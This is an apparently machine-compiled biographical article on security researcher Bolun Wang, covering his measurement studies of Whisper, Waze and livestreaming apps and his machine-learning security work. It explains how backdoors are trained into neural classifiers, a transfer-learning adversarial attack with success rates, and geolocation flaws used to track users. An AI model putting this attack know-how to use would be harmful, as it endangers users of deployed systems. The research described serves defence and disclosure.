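# Bolun Wang: from doctoral work in the SAND Lab to machine learning security

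## Who is Bolun Wang, and what is known of Wang's career?

Bolun Wang is a computer security researcher and engineer. Wang's best-known work is *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), which presents an early method for finding backdoors in neural networks. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern. Wang received a doctorate in computer science from the University of California, Santa Barbara, in 2018, was at Facebook by the end of 2020, and later moved to ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok.

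The public record of Wang's career consists mainly of a short homepage and the affiliations listed on papers. Wang's education is easy to reconstruct from these sources, but the jobs are harder to trace, and some dates are missing.

### From Tsinghua to Santa Barbara

According to Wang's homepage, Wang earned a bachelor's in electronic engineering from Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2013, then studied for a doctorate at Santa Barbara under Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng, who ran the SAND Lab. The homepage has no starting date for the doctorate, but Wang was working with the group by June 2014, the date of a preprint about investing websites with Zhao and Zheng among the co-authors. The preprint is the earliest item of Wang's on the *Bolun Wang* page of dblp, a computer science bibliography.

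Both dblp and the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Bolun Wang* entry list a 2018 doctorate, but under different dissertation titles. The title is *Improving and Securing Machine Learning Systems* in dblp and *Towards Effective and Secure Machine Learning* in the Genealogy Project. The university and year match, so this is almost certainly one thesis, perhaps under a working title and a final one. The Genealogy Project lists only one adviser, Haitao Zheng, which is the name Heather Zheng publishes under. Wang's own account lists Zhao as co-adviser and is more reliable on this point, since Zhao co-wrote nearly everything Wang published as a student.

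### The SAND Lab and its move to Chicago

Zhao and Zheng founded the SAND Lab at Santa Barbara. The name stood for Systems, Algorithms, Networking and Data, and the lab's projects were similarly varied. Its members studied behaviour on the review site Yelp and the payment app Venmo, looked for fake reviews and fake accounts, adapted short-wavelength radio to speed up data centres and mobile networks, and tested whether phones and robots could sense their surroundings by radio. In 2016 the lab drew wide press coverage for showing that fake users of the navigation app Waze could follow real ones. Wang was the second author of the study.

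In 2017 the lab's two founders moved to the University of Chicago and took the lab with them. *New Computer Science Faculty Bring Expertise in Security, Big Data, Mobile Networking*, a university news article about that year's appointments, reports that both wanted to work with specialists in business, law and medicine. Zheng also said that data science was becoming a meeting point for many disciplines, and that Chicago was putting new resources into computing as its department grew. Both received named professorships that the university had created with part of a $10.5 million gift. Because the article comes from the university that hired them, it is likely to emphasize Chicago's attractions, and the founders may have had other reasons for moving.

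In the same article, Zhao described how the lab chose its problems, and the description fits Wang's papers well. Zhao said the aim was "understanding the security and privacy implications of real live systems", often together with the companies that ran them. The lab would find a flaw and help fix it, and the company would help with research that outsiders could not have done alone. After the Waze study, the group worked with Waze and its owner, Google, on a fix.

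The lab's interests have since shifted. On Zhao's current faculty page at the University of Chicago, the S in SAND stands for Security, and Zhao says he moved into machine learning security in 2016. Wang's first paper on machine learning came out the following year, so Wang's change of subject was part of the lab's wider shift.

Wang received the degree from Santa Barbara a year after the lab moved to Chicago. *Neural Cleanse* lists seven authors, and Wang is the only one with two affiliations, Santa Barbara and Chicago, along with a Santa Barbara e-mail address. The slides for the talk that Wang and colleagues gave on the paper list only Santa Barbara. *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2019), first posted in April 2019, describes a defence that plants deliberate weak spots in a model to catch attackers. It lists Wang under Chicago alone, with a Chicago address. The simplest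 explanation is that Wang remained a Santa Barbara student while working in the lab in Chicago. Wang may also have stayed at Chicago for a time after graduating, but an author line can equally record where a project began.

### Collaborators

Wang's homepage lists 12 papers published between 2014 and 2020. Zhao and Zheng co-wrote 11 of them. The other co-authors change with the subject. Gang Wang, another member of the early team, co-wrote all seven papers about online services but none about machine learning. Bimal Viswanath and Yuanshun Yao first appear with the machine learning work, Viswanath on four papers and Yao on three.

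| Period | Subject | Papers on the homepage | Main collaborators (papers shared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2018 | Online services | 7 | Zhao and Zheng (7), Gang Wang (7), Tianyi Wang (6), Ana Nika (3) |
| 2017–2020 | Machine learning, with the SAND Lab | 4 | Zhao and Zheng (4), Viswanath (3), Yao (3), Shawn Shan (2) |
| 2020 | Deepfake images, with Virginia Tech | 1 | Viswanath, Jiameng Pu, Neal Mangaokar, Chandan Reddy (1 each) |

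The periods overlap because a journal version of the Waze work came out in 2018, well after Wang had started working on machine learning. Viswanath is the only collaborator who connects Wang's years in the lab to the period that followed. He had a post at Virginia Tech by the time of *Neural Cleanse*, and Wang's last known papers came from there.

Wang is first author of three of the 12 papers: a 2016 study of livestreaming, a 2018 attack on models built by transfer learning (reusing a large trained model as the base for a new one), and *Neural Cleanse*. In this field the first author has usually done most of the work, so these three papers are the safest evidence of what Wang did personally. Wang also worked on the other nine, but how much of the work was Wang's is unknown.

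### Facebook, then ByteDance

Wang's homepage lists no employer before ByteDance, but two papers on deepfakes (images or videos that a neural network has fabricated or altered) give Facebook as an earlier affiliation. *NoiseScope* (Pu, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2020), which presents a method for detecting computer-generated images, lists an e-mail address for Wang ending in fb.com. The same address appears a few months later in *Deepfake Videos in the Wild* (Pu, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2021), a survey of real-world deepfakes. The 2021 paper is missing from Wang's homepage, but the address and the co-authors leave little doubt that this is the same person.

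Wang was at Facebook (renamed Meta in October 2021) by December 2020, when *NoiseScope* listed that affiliation, and could have started there at any time in the previous two years. The honeypot paper by Shan and colleagues does not narrow this down much. Its conference version, published in November 2020, still lists Wang at Chicago, but that affiliation was most likely carried over from the first version, from 2019.

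There is also no description of Wang's job at Facebook. The deepfake papers are relevant to the company's interests. Pu and colleagues give Facebook as an example of a possible user, which could check profile pictures for fakes, and they also tested the winning entry from Facebook's deepfake detection contest. Wang may have worked on deepfakes at Facebook, but the research could equally have been a side project with an old colleague, since Wang was the only author from Facebook on either paper and the first authors were academics.

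A copy of Wang's homepage from December 31, 2025 describes Wang as an "Engineer at ByteDance" who leads the team protecting what the company calls TikTok's "Community Health". The team is part of a larger one called Business Risk Integrated Control, or BRIC. Wang does not explain either name. Judging by the names alone, the team protects a live service and its users from abuse, and belongs to a business risk department rather than a research laboratory. The page doesn't say when Wang left Facebook for ByteDance, and the job description may be much older than the copy, since the page's list of papers stops at December 2020.

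As of February 2026, the dblp page lists no paper after 2021 with any of Wang's known co-authors. An engineer in a company's risk department has little reason to publish, so this gap doesn't show whether Wang is still at ByteDance.

### Other people called Bolun Wang

Wang's dblp page is misleading at first because it combines the work of several people with the same name. One specializes in computational geometry and writes with Daniele Panozzo, Xin Jiang and Helmut Pottmann on collision detection and curved surfaces. Another works with Jiangmiao Pang and Yilun Chen on robots that follow spoken or written instructions. A third contributed to RWKV, an alternative design for language models. The page also lists papers on birdsong, medical scans, electric motors and building façades.

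Publication dates don't distinguish these people, since the geometer and the security researcher both published heavily in 2020 and 2021. A similar research topic isn't enough to identify the security researcher either. In 2025 a Bolun Wang was first author of a paper on protecting private data when many parties train a model together. There is no good reason to credit it to the security researcher, even though it sounds like a continuation of the work described here, because none of its other three authors has any known connection with the SAND Lab or Virginia Tech.

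Co-authors are a much better test of which papers are Wang's. Every paper that can safely be attributed to Wang lists Zhao, Zheng or Viswanath as a co-author. Of the 53 records on the dblp page, 20 meet this test, and the dissertation brings the total to 21. Several of these are preprints or posters of papers already on the homepage. Three are additional works: the 2021 deepfake survey, a 2018 preprint on eavesdropping on wireless signals, and a 2019 paper on using deep learning to spot irregularities in radio traffic.

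### Some terms

Most of Wang's later papers are about *neural network classifiers*. A classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to assign each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as the name of the person in a photograph. Shan and colleagues write this as a function $F_\theta : X \to Y$ from possible inputs to labels, where $\theta$ stands for the numbers learned in training. Even the example in the *Neural Cleanse* slides, a three-layer network for reading handwritten digits, has 25 million of these numbers. Nobody can tell from them what the network will do with a new image. Its owner can test it on the images at hand, but can only hope that it behaves the same way on others.

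An *adversarial input* exploits this without any change to the model. The attacker takes an input $x$ and adds a small alteration $\epsilon$, often too slight for a person to notice, so that the model gives a wrong label $y_t$ of the attacker's choosing:

$$F_\theta(x+\epsilon) = y_t \neq F_\theta(x)$$

An attacker who has the model's parameters can compute how its error changes with each pixel, then change every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error. The alteration is specific to that image and will normally do nothing if added to a different one.

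An attacker creates a *backdoor* by changing the model itself. Wang and colleagues define a backdoor as a hidden pattern, trained into a network, that produces unexpected behaviour if and only if a specific *trigger* is in the input. The trigger might be a small white square in the corner of a picture. The model then gives the *target label* to any picture containing the square and works normally on pictures without the square. In one of their examples, a face recognition system identifies anyone as Bill Gates if a certain symbol appears on or near their face.

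The standard way to install a backdoor is BadNets, an attack that Gu and colleagues devised before Wang worked on the problem. The attacker chooses a trigger and a target label, stamps the trigger on a random subset of the training images, changes those images' labels to the target label, and trains the model on the mixture. In tests on handwritten digits, the attack succeeded on more than 99% of stamped images without reducing accuracy on ordinary ones. The attacker could be a dishonest employee, an outside firm hired to train the model, or a stranger who posts an "improved" version of a popular model online. Teaching a model that one photograph of Barack Obama shows Bill Gates is not a backdoor under this definition, because no trigger would cause the same error on other faces.

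*Neural Cleanse* uses "adversarial input" for an image with the trigger on it, but the term usually means an image with changes tailored to it. Calling an image with the trigger a "triggered input" avoids the confusion.

Wang spent the first years in the SAND Lab mostly on *measurement studies*, in which researchers collect large-scale data from a running service to learn how it works and where it fails. On the homepage, Wang still expresses a particular interest in measurement studies of mobile apps, social networks and crowdsourcing systems.

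## What did Wang study before neural networks?

Six of Wang's seven papers about online services come from four measurement studies, which covered an anonymous social network, two investing sites, the navigation app Waze and two livestreaming apps. Three of the studies found a security flaw, which the researchers reported to the company concerned. Gang Wang led the first three studies, with Bolun Wang as second or third author, and Bolun Wang led the fourth.

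### Strangers on Whisper

Whisper was a phone app for posting short anonymous messages, called whispers, on top of a picture. Users had nicknames but no friend lists or searchable history. For *Whispers in the Dark*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2014) recorded the whole public stream from February 6 to May 1, 2014, with the company's permission, and collected about 9.3 million whispers and 15.3 million replies from just over a million users. Bolun Wang was the second author.

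To see how people interact when they can't keep track of each other, the researchers linked any two users when one replied to the other, and compared the resulting network with similar ones from Facebook and Twitter. Whisper had 9.5 links per user, against 1.8 on Facebook and 3.9 on Twitter, but a user's contacts were less likely to be in contact with each other. The clustering coefficient, which measures this on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.033 on Whisper, 0.059 on Facebook and 0.048 on Twitter. Only 13% of users came across the same person in more than one conversation, and most of these repeat meetings seemed to happen by chance. In 75% of these pairs, the users were within 40 miles of each other, the range of the app's list of nearby posts.

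About 30% of users stopped posting within a day or two of their first post. A machine learning model could predict which users would do so with up to 85% accuracy from their first week of activity, compared with 50% for guessing. Moderation was heavy but slow. About 18% of whispers disappeared, mostly sexual ones, and deletions peaked three to nine hours after posting. More than half of all replies arrived within the first hour, so many readers had probably already seen the offending posts.

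Whisper's users were also less anonymous than they seemed. Each post carried a permanent identifier, invisible in the app, that let outsiders link all of a person's posts. Whisper removed the identifier in June 2014 after the researchers reported it.

The list of nearby posts was a more serious problem because it showed the reader's distance from each author. Whisper added random errors to the distances, but its servers accepted any claimed location and any number of requests, so an outsider could average out the errors and calculate the author's location. The researchers tried this on their own test posts in five cities and came within about 0.2 miles, close enough to work out someone's home or workplace. They advised Whisper to limit requests or remove the distances, since an attacker could average out any added noise by making more requests. Whisper fixed the flaw, but the researchers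 did not know how.

### Can a crowd pick stocks?

The next study, *Crowds on Wall Street* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2014), examined the quality of a crowd's advice. Bolun Wang was third author. The study compared Seeking Alpha, where editors vet articles by a small group of contributors, with StockTwits, where anyone can post a short message. The data covered 410,290 Seeking Alpha articles going back to 2004 and 12.7 million messages going back to 2009, which StockTwits supplied.

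The researchers wrote software to label each post as positive or negative about a stock, then checked whether the price rose or fell over the next day, week and month. The posts were almost useless as predictions. The correlation between posts and price changes never exceeded 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A correlation of 0.05 corresponds to being right about 53% of the time.

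A few authors did better. Those with the best results in 2013 had a correlation of about 0.4 for that year, but they were selected in hindsight. A fairer test, which selected authors by their 2012 results, found a 2013 correlation of about 0.12 for Seeking Alpha and no lasting skill among the best StockTwits authors.

The researchers also simulated an investor who followed the Seeking Alpha authors with the most comments in the previous year. The investor spread money evenly over 500 stocks that these authors had mentioned, and each week sold any stock they had become negative about. Over eight years the strategy gained 108%, or about 9.6% a year, while the S&P 500 index of large American companies gained 47.8%. Choosing authors by number of comments worked better than choosing them by past accuracy. The same strategy on StockTwits gained 54.5% in about four years, less than the index's 64.1%.

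The real advantage on Seeking Alpha was probably smaller than the simulation showed. The simulation ignored trading fees, which could add up with weekly trades in 500 stocks. It also had no prices for 2,579 stock symbols that had disappeared through mergers, breakups or bankruptcies, and leaving out bankrupt companies makes almost any strategy for buying stocks look better. The researchers considered the missing data too limited to matter, since all the symbols without prices accounted for only 7% of Seeking Alpha articles.

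This study found signs of manipulation rather than a software flaw. About 80% of the 199 Seeking Alpha authors and readers who answered a survey had seen articles that looked like attempts to move a stock's price. Three-quarters of the readers said they traded on the site's articles at least sometimes. The researchers left detecting manipulative articles to future work.

### Fake cars on Waze

Waze, which had about 50 million users when Google bought it in 2013, builds its traffic map from data sent by users' phones. *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2015) showed that Waze could not reliably distinguish these phones from *Sybil devices*, which are fake phones run by software. *Ghost Riders* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) gave a fuller account. Bolun Wang also wrote a contribution on his own, with the same title as the 2015 paper,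 for a conference forum for doctoral students (Wang, 2016).

A single slow-moving fake car could make Waze show a traffic jam on an empty road. If real drivers were present, Waze gave extra weight to the speed of the larger group, so a larger group of fake cars could outweigh them. In one test, the researchers ran 1,000 fake cars from a single server and maintained a fake jam on a rural Texas highway for an hour. Waze directs its users around jams, so an attacker could have used the same method to reroute real traffic. Fake reports of accidents and roadworks also appeared on Google Maps, but the fake jams did not.

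The researchers had approval from their university's ethics board. They ran these tests in the middle of the night on empty roads and stopped two of them when real users came near.

The threat to privacy was worse, because an attacker could follow drivers unseen. Waze displayed nearby drivers on the map, and a Sybil device could request this information for any place by faking its location. The researchers tested this on a simulated car of their own and followed it to its destination both times, capturing 16 of its 18 position reports in downtown Los Angeles and 19 of 20 on a highway. Waze gave users a new identification number for each session, but it also revealed the exact second when they had created their accounts. An attacker could use that time to recognize the same person for months.

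### A defence based on physical proximity

Waze could not solve the problem just by checking each phone, because attackers control their own devices and can forge what the devices send. They can also get past e-mail and text-message checks cheaply. Wang and colleagues tried instead to make large numbers of fake devices expensive, using the fact that real phones come near each other on the road and software does not. The defence has five steps:

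1. When two phones appear to be within about 80 metres of each other, Waze's server sends one of them a random code to broadcast over WiFi.
2. The other phone sends back the code it has received. WiFi has a short range, so a correct answer is evidence that the phones really are close together.
3. The server records a link between the two accounts and strengthens it each time they meet. Over time, the links form a network that the researchers call a *proximity graph*.
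4. A few WiFi hotspots with known locations, such as those in hotels, act as trusted starting points. Phones that connect through them are linked to them.
5. An existing algorithm, SybilRank, spreads trust from these points through the network and ranks the accounts by how much reaches them.

If $w_{uv}$ is the strength of the link between accounts $u$ and $v$, and $T_k(u)$ is the trust that $u$ holds after $k$ rounds, the next round gives $v$

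$$T_{k+1}(v)=\sum_u T_k(u)\,\frac{w_{uv}}{\sum_x w_{ux}}$$

Each account divides its trust among its contacts in proportion to how often it has met them. After a few rounds, the algorithm divides each account's trust by its number of links, so that accounts don't score higher just for having many links. The accounts with the lowest scores are the suspects. An attacker can create any number of links between fake devices, but can link them to real drivers only by taking physical phones out on the road, so little trust reaches the fakes.

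The researchers tested the WiFi step with real cars travelling at an average of 65 miles per hour. The second phone received the code 98% of the time when the cars were less than 80 metres apart, and less than 10% of the time when they were more than 140 metres apart.

They tested the detection step only in simulation, with 10,000 real users and 1,000 fake ones. They scored it by the probability that a random fake account would rank below a random real one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Against an attacker with one physical phone, the score stayed above 0.983 even when that phone had made 50,000 links to real users. The attacker needed at least 500 physical phones, or one for every two fakes, to bring the score down to 0.5. Small groups of fakes were harder to catch, with a score of 0.90 for a group of 20.

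These figures may not carry over to Waze. The researchers had no suitable data on real drivers' movements, so they generated the encounters from a mathematical model, and they did not expect Waze to get exactly the same numbers. New users would also look suspicious until they had met other drivers, so the researchers suggested limiting them temporarily instead of banning them.

### Press attention and repairs

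The researchers tried to warn Waze before they first wrote up the work in November 2014. Their contacts in Google's security and Android teams could not reach the right people, but Niels Provos, a security engineer at Google, eventually passed the findings on.

Waze later stopped reporting the positions of users who weren't driving and hid the start and end of each trip. The researchers estimated that this cut the location data available to an attacker almost tenfold. The date is unclear, since the 2018 paper gives October 2015, the conference paper gives April 2016, and the security company Sophos dates the end of background tracking to January 2016. Waze wrote in its documentation that the purpose was to save energy, so the warning may not have prompted the change.

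Drivers with the app open could still be tracked, so the researchers took the story to the news outlet Fusion. The reporter Kashmir Hill let them track her for three days in San Francisco and Las Vegas, as she describes in Splinter's *If you use Waze, hackers can stalk you*. The story came out on April 26, 2016, and more than 20 news reports followed within a day.

Waze replied that Hill had made the tracking much easier by giving the researchers her username and location. According to Mobile World Live, it also said that its map showed car positions that were minutes old, and only for a random selection of the cars in the area. Hill agreed that she had made the tracking easier, but replied in Splinter's *Waze comes up with a fix for hack that let researchers track users' movements* that a person's home or workplace is not hard to find out. The random selection offered little protection,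 since the researchers' earlier tests had shown that repeated requests would eventually reveal nearly everyone.

Waze also announced new safeguards within a day of the story, including a new format for the app's messages. The researchers decoded the format in less than a day, and the tracking worked again.

In May 2016 a Waze product manager contacted the researchers and proposed working together. Waze then began to require verification by text message before showing identifying details of nearby drivers, but the researchers got around this with a temporary phone number. Waze also removed usernames and account creation times, as the researchers had recommended. This was more effective and made it very hard to follow someone from one trip to the next. As of the 2018 paper, an attacker could still track people who were driving with the app open. The researchers had also suggested their proximity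 defence to Waze, but they reported only simpler improvements.

### The price of live video

In *Anatomy of a Personalized Livestreaming System* (2016), Wang, Zhang and colleagues studied Periscope, a Twitter app for broadcasting live video from a phone, and its rival Meerkat. They recorded details of 19.6 million Periscope broadcasts with 705 million views over three months in 2015, and of 164,000 Meerkat broadcasts with 3.8 million views over one month. Periscope's daily broadcasts more than tripled during the study, while Meerkat's fell by almost half in a month, after Twitter had cut off Meerkat's access to users' Twitter contacts.

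Viewers on these apps could send comments and "hearts" while they watched. If the video reached them late, their reactions could seem to be for the wrong moment. Periscope's developers found that feedback had to reach the broadcaster within two to five seconds, according to *SF Video Tech*, Heavybit's announcement of a talk by a Periscope engineer.

Periscope could not easily provide this speed to everyone. For roughly the first 100 to 200 viewers, its servers sent out the video as it came in, which took a lot of work for each viewer. For later arrivals, the servers cut the video into chunks, and each viewer's phone checked regularly for the next one. This took less work, but viewers had to wait for each chunk to be completed and then for their phone's next check. Phones also stored some video before playing it to avoid interruptions, which added more delay. Longer chunks would let the servers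 handle more broadcasts but lengthen the wait, so Wang and colleagues expected the apps to become less interactive as they grew unless their design changed. They did find an easy way to reduce the delay, because in simulations based on recorded streams, phones could store half as much video in advance without making playback worse.

Both apps also had a flaw that let an attacker hijack someone else's broadcast. The researchers suspected that the companies' focus on growth was partly to blame. They reported the flaw to both chief executives in August 2015, more than a year before the paper appeared, and proposed a lightweight fix.

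### A shared method

On the homepage, Wang describes the goal of this research as understanding internet systems, finding security problems and offering practical solutions. In the Whisper, Waze and livestreaming studies, the researchers did all three from outside the companies. They tested their Waze defence on the road and in simulations, but for Whisper they only gave advice. The investing study fits this description less well, but it also produced a practical tool, which used readers' comments to find good authors and which the researchers tested on past prices.

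The companies often helped, and Zhao later said the same of the lab's work in general. The researchers had Whisper's permission, StockTwits's archive, and special access from Periscope to collect data. They stopped collecting from Meerkat when its managers said the requests were putting a noticeable load on its servers.

Machine learning was already used in this work to label StockTwits messages and predict which users would leave Whisper. In 2017, Wang and others in the lab studied machine learning itself, measuring commercial services that train models for their customers.

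## How did Wang turn to the security of neural networks?

Wang's first machine learning project measured the performance of commercial training services and had little to do with security. The lab began the measurements in October 2016, a month before the livestreaming study appeared. A second project, an attack on neural networks, followed in 2018. Wang's dissertation that year, *Improving and Securing Machine Learning Systems*, combined these two projects with a third, on backdoors, under a single argument.

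### The argument of the dissertation

Wang starts from the fact that people can't interpret a machine learning model. As a result, designers can't easily tell which of their choices make a model better or worse. Users also can't be sure how it will treat untested inputs, especially ones that an attacker has designed, and they can't check it for backdoors.

Making the models fully transparent would solve most of these problems, but Wang saw no sign of a breakthrough soon, and the threats already applied to systems in use. Wang therefore proposed to leave the models opaque, measure their behaviour from outside and build separate tools to protect them. The three parts of the dissertation cover performance, adversarial inputs and backdoors, and each matches a paper that Wang co-wrote. The part on backdoors became *Neural Cleanse*.

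Wang's homepage similarly describes the thesis as a study of weaknesses that come from the "non-transparent nature" of deep learning. Wang takes no position on AI governance, the larger risks of AI, or alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) in either the homepage or the thesis abstract.

### Measuring machine learning services

For the first part, the lab applied its measurement method to six services that train a model on labelled data a customer uploads. In *Complexity vs. Performance*, Yao, Xiao and colleagues (2017) gave all six the same 119 datasets, from fields such as biology, finance and computer games. The datasets ranged from 15 to 245,057 examples, and every task had two possible labels. Wang was the third of six authors.

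The services differed in how much they let customers decide. The researchers compared three choices: how to prepare the data and select features, which learning algorithm to use, and how to set its parameters. They also ran scikit-learn, a free software library with even more options, on their own computers. They made more than 1.7 million measurements of Microsoft's service alone.

They scored each model by its F-score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of the model's positive answers that are correct) and recall $R$ (the share of true positives that it finds):

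$$F=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A perfect model scores 1. The table gives averages over all the datasets.

| Service | Choices open to the customer | Default settings | Best settings for each dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | None | 0.706 | 0.706 |
| ABM | None | 0.694 | 0.694 |
| Amazon | Parameters | 0.748 | 0.761 |
| BigML | Algorithm, parameters | 0.688 | 0.789 |
| PredictionIO | Algorithm, parameters | 0.672 | 0.828 |
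| Microsoft | Data preparation, algorithm, parameters | 0.655 | 0.837 |
| scikit-learn | Data preparation, algorithm, parameters | 0.672 | 0.839 |

More control made better results possible but also bad results more likely. Microsoft's service scored lowest with default settings and highest of the six when tuned. A customer who used the same Microsoft settings for every dataset could have averaged anywhere from 0.49 to 0.75, depending on the settings.

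Choosing the right algorithm mattered most, raising scores by 14.6% on average, compared with 6.1% for feature selection and 3.4% for parameters. Customers didn't need much expertise to benefit. On Microsoft's service, trying three algorithms at random and keeping the best gave an average score of 0.76, only 5% below trying all eight.

The scores for the best settings probably overstate the performance of the services with the most options, because the researchers picked those settings by their scores on the test data. Among thousands of attempts, some will do well by luck, particularly on small datasets. The result for three algorithms is more reliable because it involves far less searching.

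Yao and colleagues also tested how Google and ABM, the two services that offered no choices, handled different kinds of data. They gave each service one dataset that a straight line could divide and another in which one group surrounded the other, then asked for the label of every point on a grid of 10,000. Both services separated the first dataset with a straight line and drew a closed boundary in the second, so they were evidently adapting their algorithms to the data. But they did not always choose well. On 64 datasets where the researchers could infer the type of algorithm, trying two standard algorithms and keeping the better one beat Google 43 times and ABM 48 times. The researchers could not confirm their inferences with the companies.

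The rankings are out of date. *How Good are Machine Learning Clouds?*, a later comparison of such services by Jiang, Wei and colleagues, reports that more providers now automate the choice of features, algorithms and parameters. But the study supports Wang's view that outsiders can learn useful things about a model from its outputs alone. It did not cover deliberate attacks, the subject of the second part of the dissertation.

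### One Teacher, many Students

Training a large image classifier from scratch takes a lot of computation and data. Google's InceptionV3 took two weeks on eight graphics processors and about 1.28 million labelled images. Transfer learning lets a small company avoid most of this work. The company copies a public model (the Teacher), replaces its last layer, and trains the result (the Student) on its own pictures. Often it trains only the new layer and leaves the copied layers unchanged.

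Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, built a Student this way to recognize 65 people from ten photographs each. It was right 93.47% of the time, while the same network trained from scratch did no better than guessing. In the slides for their talk, they describe the drawback as a lack of diversity. Many companies build on the same few Teachers, so an attacker who studies one Teacher can prepare attacks on all its Students.

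Suppose the attacker wants a Student to mistake a photograph of one person, the source $x_s$, for another person, shown in a target image $x_t$. The attacker can't see the Student's parameters or its training data, but knows that its first $K$ layers are frozen copies of the Teacher's. Let $T_K(x)$ be the values that an image $x$ produces at layer $K$, known as its *internal representation*. The later layers receive nothing except these values, so the Student's answer has the form $S(x)=g(T_K(x))$, where $g$ stands for the part the attacker can't see. If the attacker alters the source image into an image $x'_s$ with the same internal representation as the target, then

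$$T_K(x'_s)=T_K(x_t)\quad\Rightarrow\quad S(x'_s)=S(x_t)$$

The Student must give both images the same label, whatever it learned in its own training.

An exact match is rarely possible without changes that a person would notice. The attacker therefore looks for the closest match within a limit:

$$\min_{x'_s}\; D\big(T_K(x'_s),\,T_K(x_t)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x'_s,x_s)<P$$

Here $D$ is the straight-line distance between the two sets of values, $d$ measures how different the altered picture looks from the original, and $P$, the *perturbation budget*, is the largest visible change allowed. For $d$, the researchers used a measure based on how people perceive images. When they limited the pixel differences directly, the attack often left "tattoo-like" patterns on faces. The calculation took about two minutes per pair of images on one graphics card, and the attacker could do it without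 querying the Student.

### Where the attack worked

The group first presented the attack in a poster, *Risks of Transferring Knowledge from Deep Models*, which covered only face recognition. The full paper added iris, traffic sign and flower recognition. For each task, the researchers tested 1,000 random pairs of source and target images. They also ran a *non-targeted* version of the attack, which succeeds if the Student gives any wrong label.

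| Task | Layers frozen | Student's normal accuracy | Targeted success | Non-targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (65 people) | 15 of 16 | 98.55% | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises (1,000 people) | 15 of 16 | 88.27% | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs (43 types) | 10 of 16 | 96.16% | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| Flowers (102 types) | 0 of 50 | 95.59% | 1.1% | 37.25% |

The attack was more successful when the Student had kept nearly all of the Teacher's layers than when training had changed them. The tasks also differ in other ways, so the table alone doesn't prove that freezing the layers was the reason. The researchers then trained a second Student on the same 102 types of flower, this time with all the copied layers frozen, and the targeted attack succeeded 99.4% of the time. This is better evidence, although the second Student also had a different Teacher. The perfect non-targeted score for irises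 means less, because the iris model was so sensitive to noise that almost any alteration caused an error.

Retraining every layer is therefore safer, but it needs more data than many users have. When the researchers cut the face dataset from 90 to 50 pictures per person, retraining only the last layer still gave 97.69% accuracy, but retraining two more layers reduced it to 19.1%.

An attacker must also know which Teacher a Student came from. To find out, the researchers made a "fingerprint" image for each candidate Teacher, designed to produce zeros at the last copied layer. If the Student came from that Teacher, its scores for the different labels depend only on the new layer's fixed starting values. These values are nearly equal, so the scores are too. If the Student came from a different Teacher, the scores are very uneven. This method identified the Teacher of all seven Students tested,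 each of which had only its last layer retrained.

The researchers then followed the transfer learning tutorials for Google Cloud ML, Microsoft's CNTK and Facebook's PyTorch. Against Students with frozen layers, the attack succeeded 96.5%, 99.4% and 88.0% of the time, respectively. Google's tutorial froze the layers by default, but Microsoft's did not, so the 99.4% applies only to customers who changed that setting. On PyTorch, retraining every layer only lowered the success rate to 87.4%. The researchers thought the brief, gentle retraining had hardly changed the Teacher's parameters. The PyTorch example was also easy to attack because the model only distinguished ants from bees, so any error produced the attacker's chosen label.

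Wang and colleagues attacked only models they had built themselves, and told researchers at Google, Microsoft and Facebook about the problem before publishing.

Later work found similar inherited weaknesses in newer models. In *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025) attacked widely reused vision models and disrupted image captioning, image search and depth estimation as well as classification. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) describes an attack designed to force a chosen result on any model built from a public one, even when the attacker doesn't know what the derived model is for.

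### Defending a model without understanding it

The researchers tested two defences. The simpler one deletes a random share of the pixels before the image reaches the Student, repeats this three times and takes a majority vote. It needs no retraining, but an attacker can prepare for it by including random deletions when designing the image.

The stronger defence retrains the whole Student so that its internal representations move away from the Teacher's. The training still minimizes classification errors, but under the condition that

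$$\sum_{x}\big\|\,|W_s|\circ\big(T_K(x)-S_K(x)\big)\big\|_2>D_{th}$$

The sum runs over the training images, and $S_K(x)$ is the Student's internal representation at layer $K$. The weights $|W_s|$ give more importance to neurons with a larger effect on the next layer, and $D_{th}$ is the minimum total distance from the Teacher.

| Student | Normal accuracy | Targeted success | Non-targeted success |
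|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, no defence | 98.55% | 92.6% | 100% |
| Faces, about 40% of pixels deleted | 91.4% | 30.3% | 92.47% |
| Faces, retrained | 95.69% | 30.87% | 91.45% |
| Irises, no defence | 88.27% | 100% | 100% |
| Irises, 2% of pixels deleted | 51.93% | 55.5% | 100% |
| Irises, retrained | 91.0% | 12.6% | 94.83% |

(The targeted attack on irises starts from 100% here, slightly above its 95.9% in the main test.)

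Retraining reduced accuracy by less than three percentage points on faces and improved it on irises. It also defeated the fingerprint method. The main drawback was computing time, since training the face model took two hours instead of several minutes. The researchers suggested a third defence, in which several Students with different Teachers vote on each answer, but did not test it. They noted that other researchers had already fooled similar groups of models.

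The retraining results are good evidence for Wang's practical approach. The attack relied on a close match between Student and Teacher, and the defence removed that match without anyone needing to know what any neuron represented.

Non-targeted attacks, however, still succeeded more than 90% of the time. An attacker who will accept any wrong label doesn't need such a precise match. Stopping these attacks would require some assurance about how the model treats untested pictures, which is hard to get because the model is opaque.

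The defence may also be weaker against an attacker who adapts to it. Wang and colleagues saw no clear way for an attacker to get around the retraining, because an outsider lacks the Student's training data. But they did not report testing the defence against attackers who ignore the Teacher and learn about the Student through repeated queries, an established method that is slower and easier to detect. They also acknowledged that most existing defences against adversarial inputs had failed against new attacks.

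## What did Neural Cleanse and the later papers contribute?

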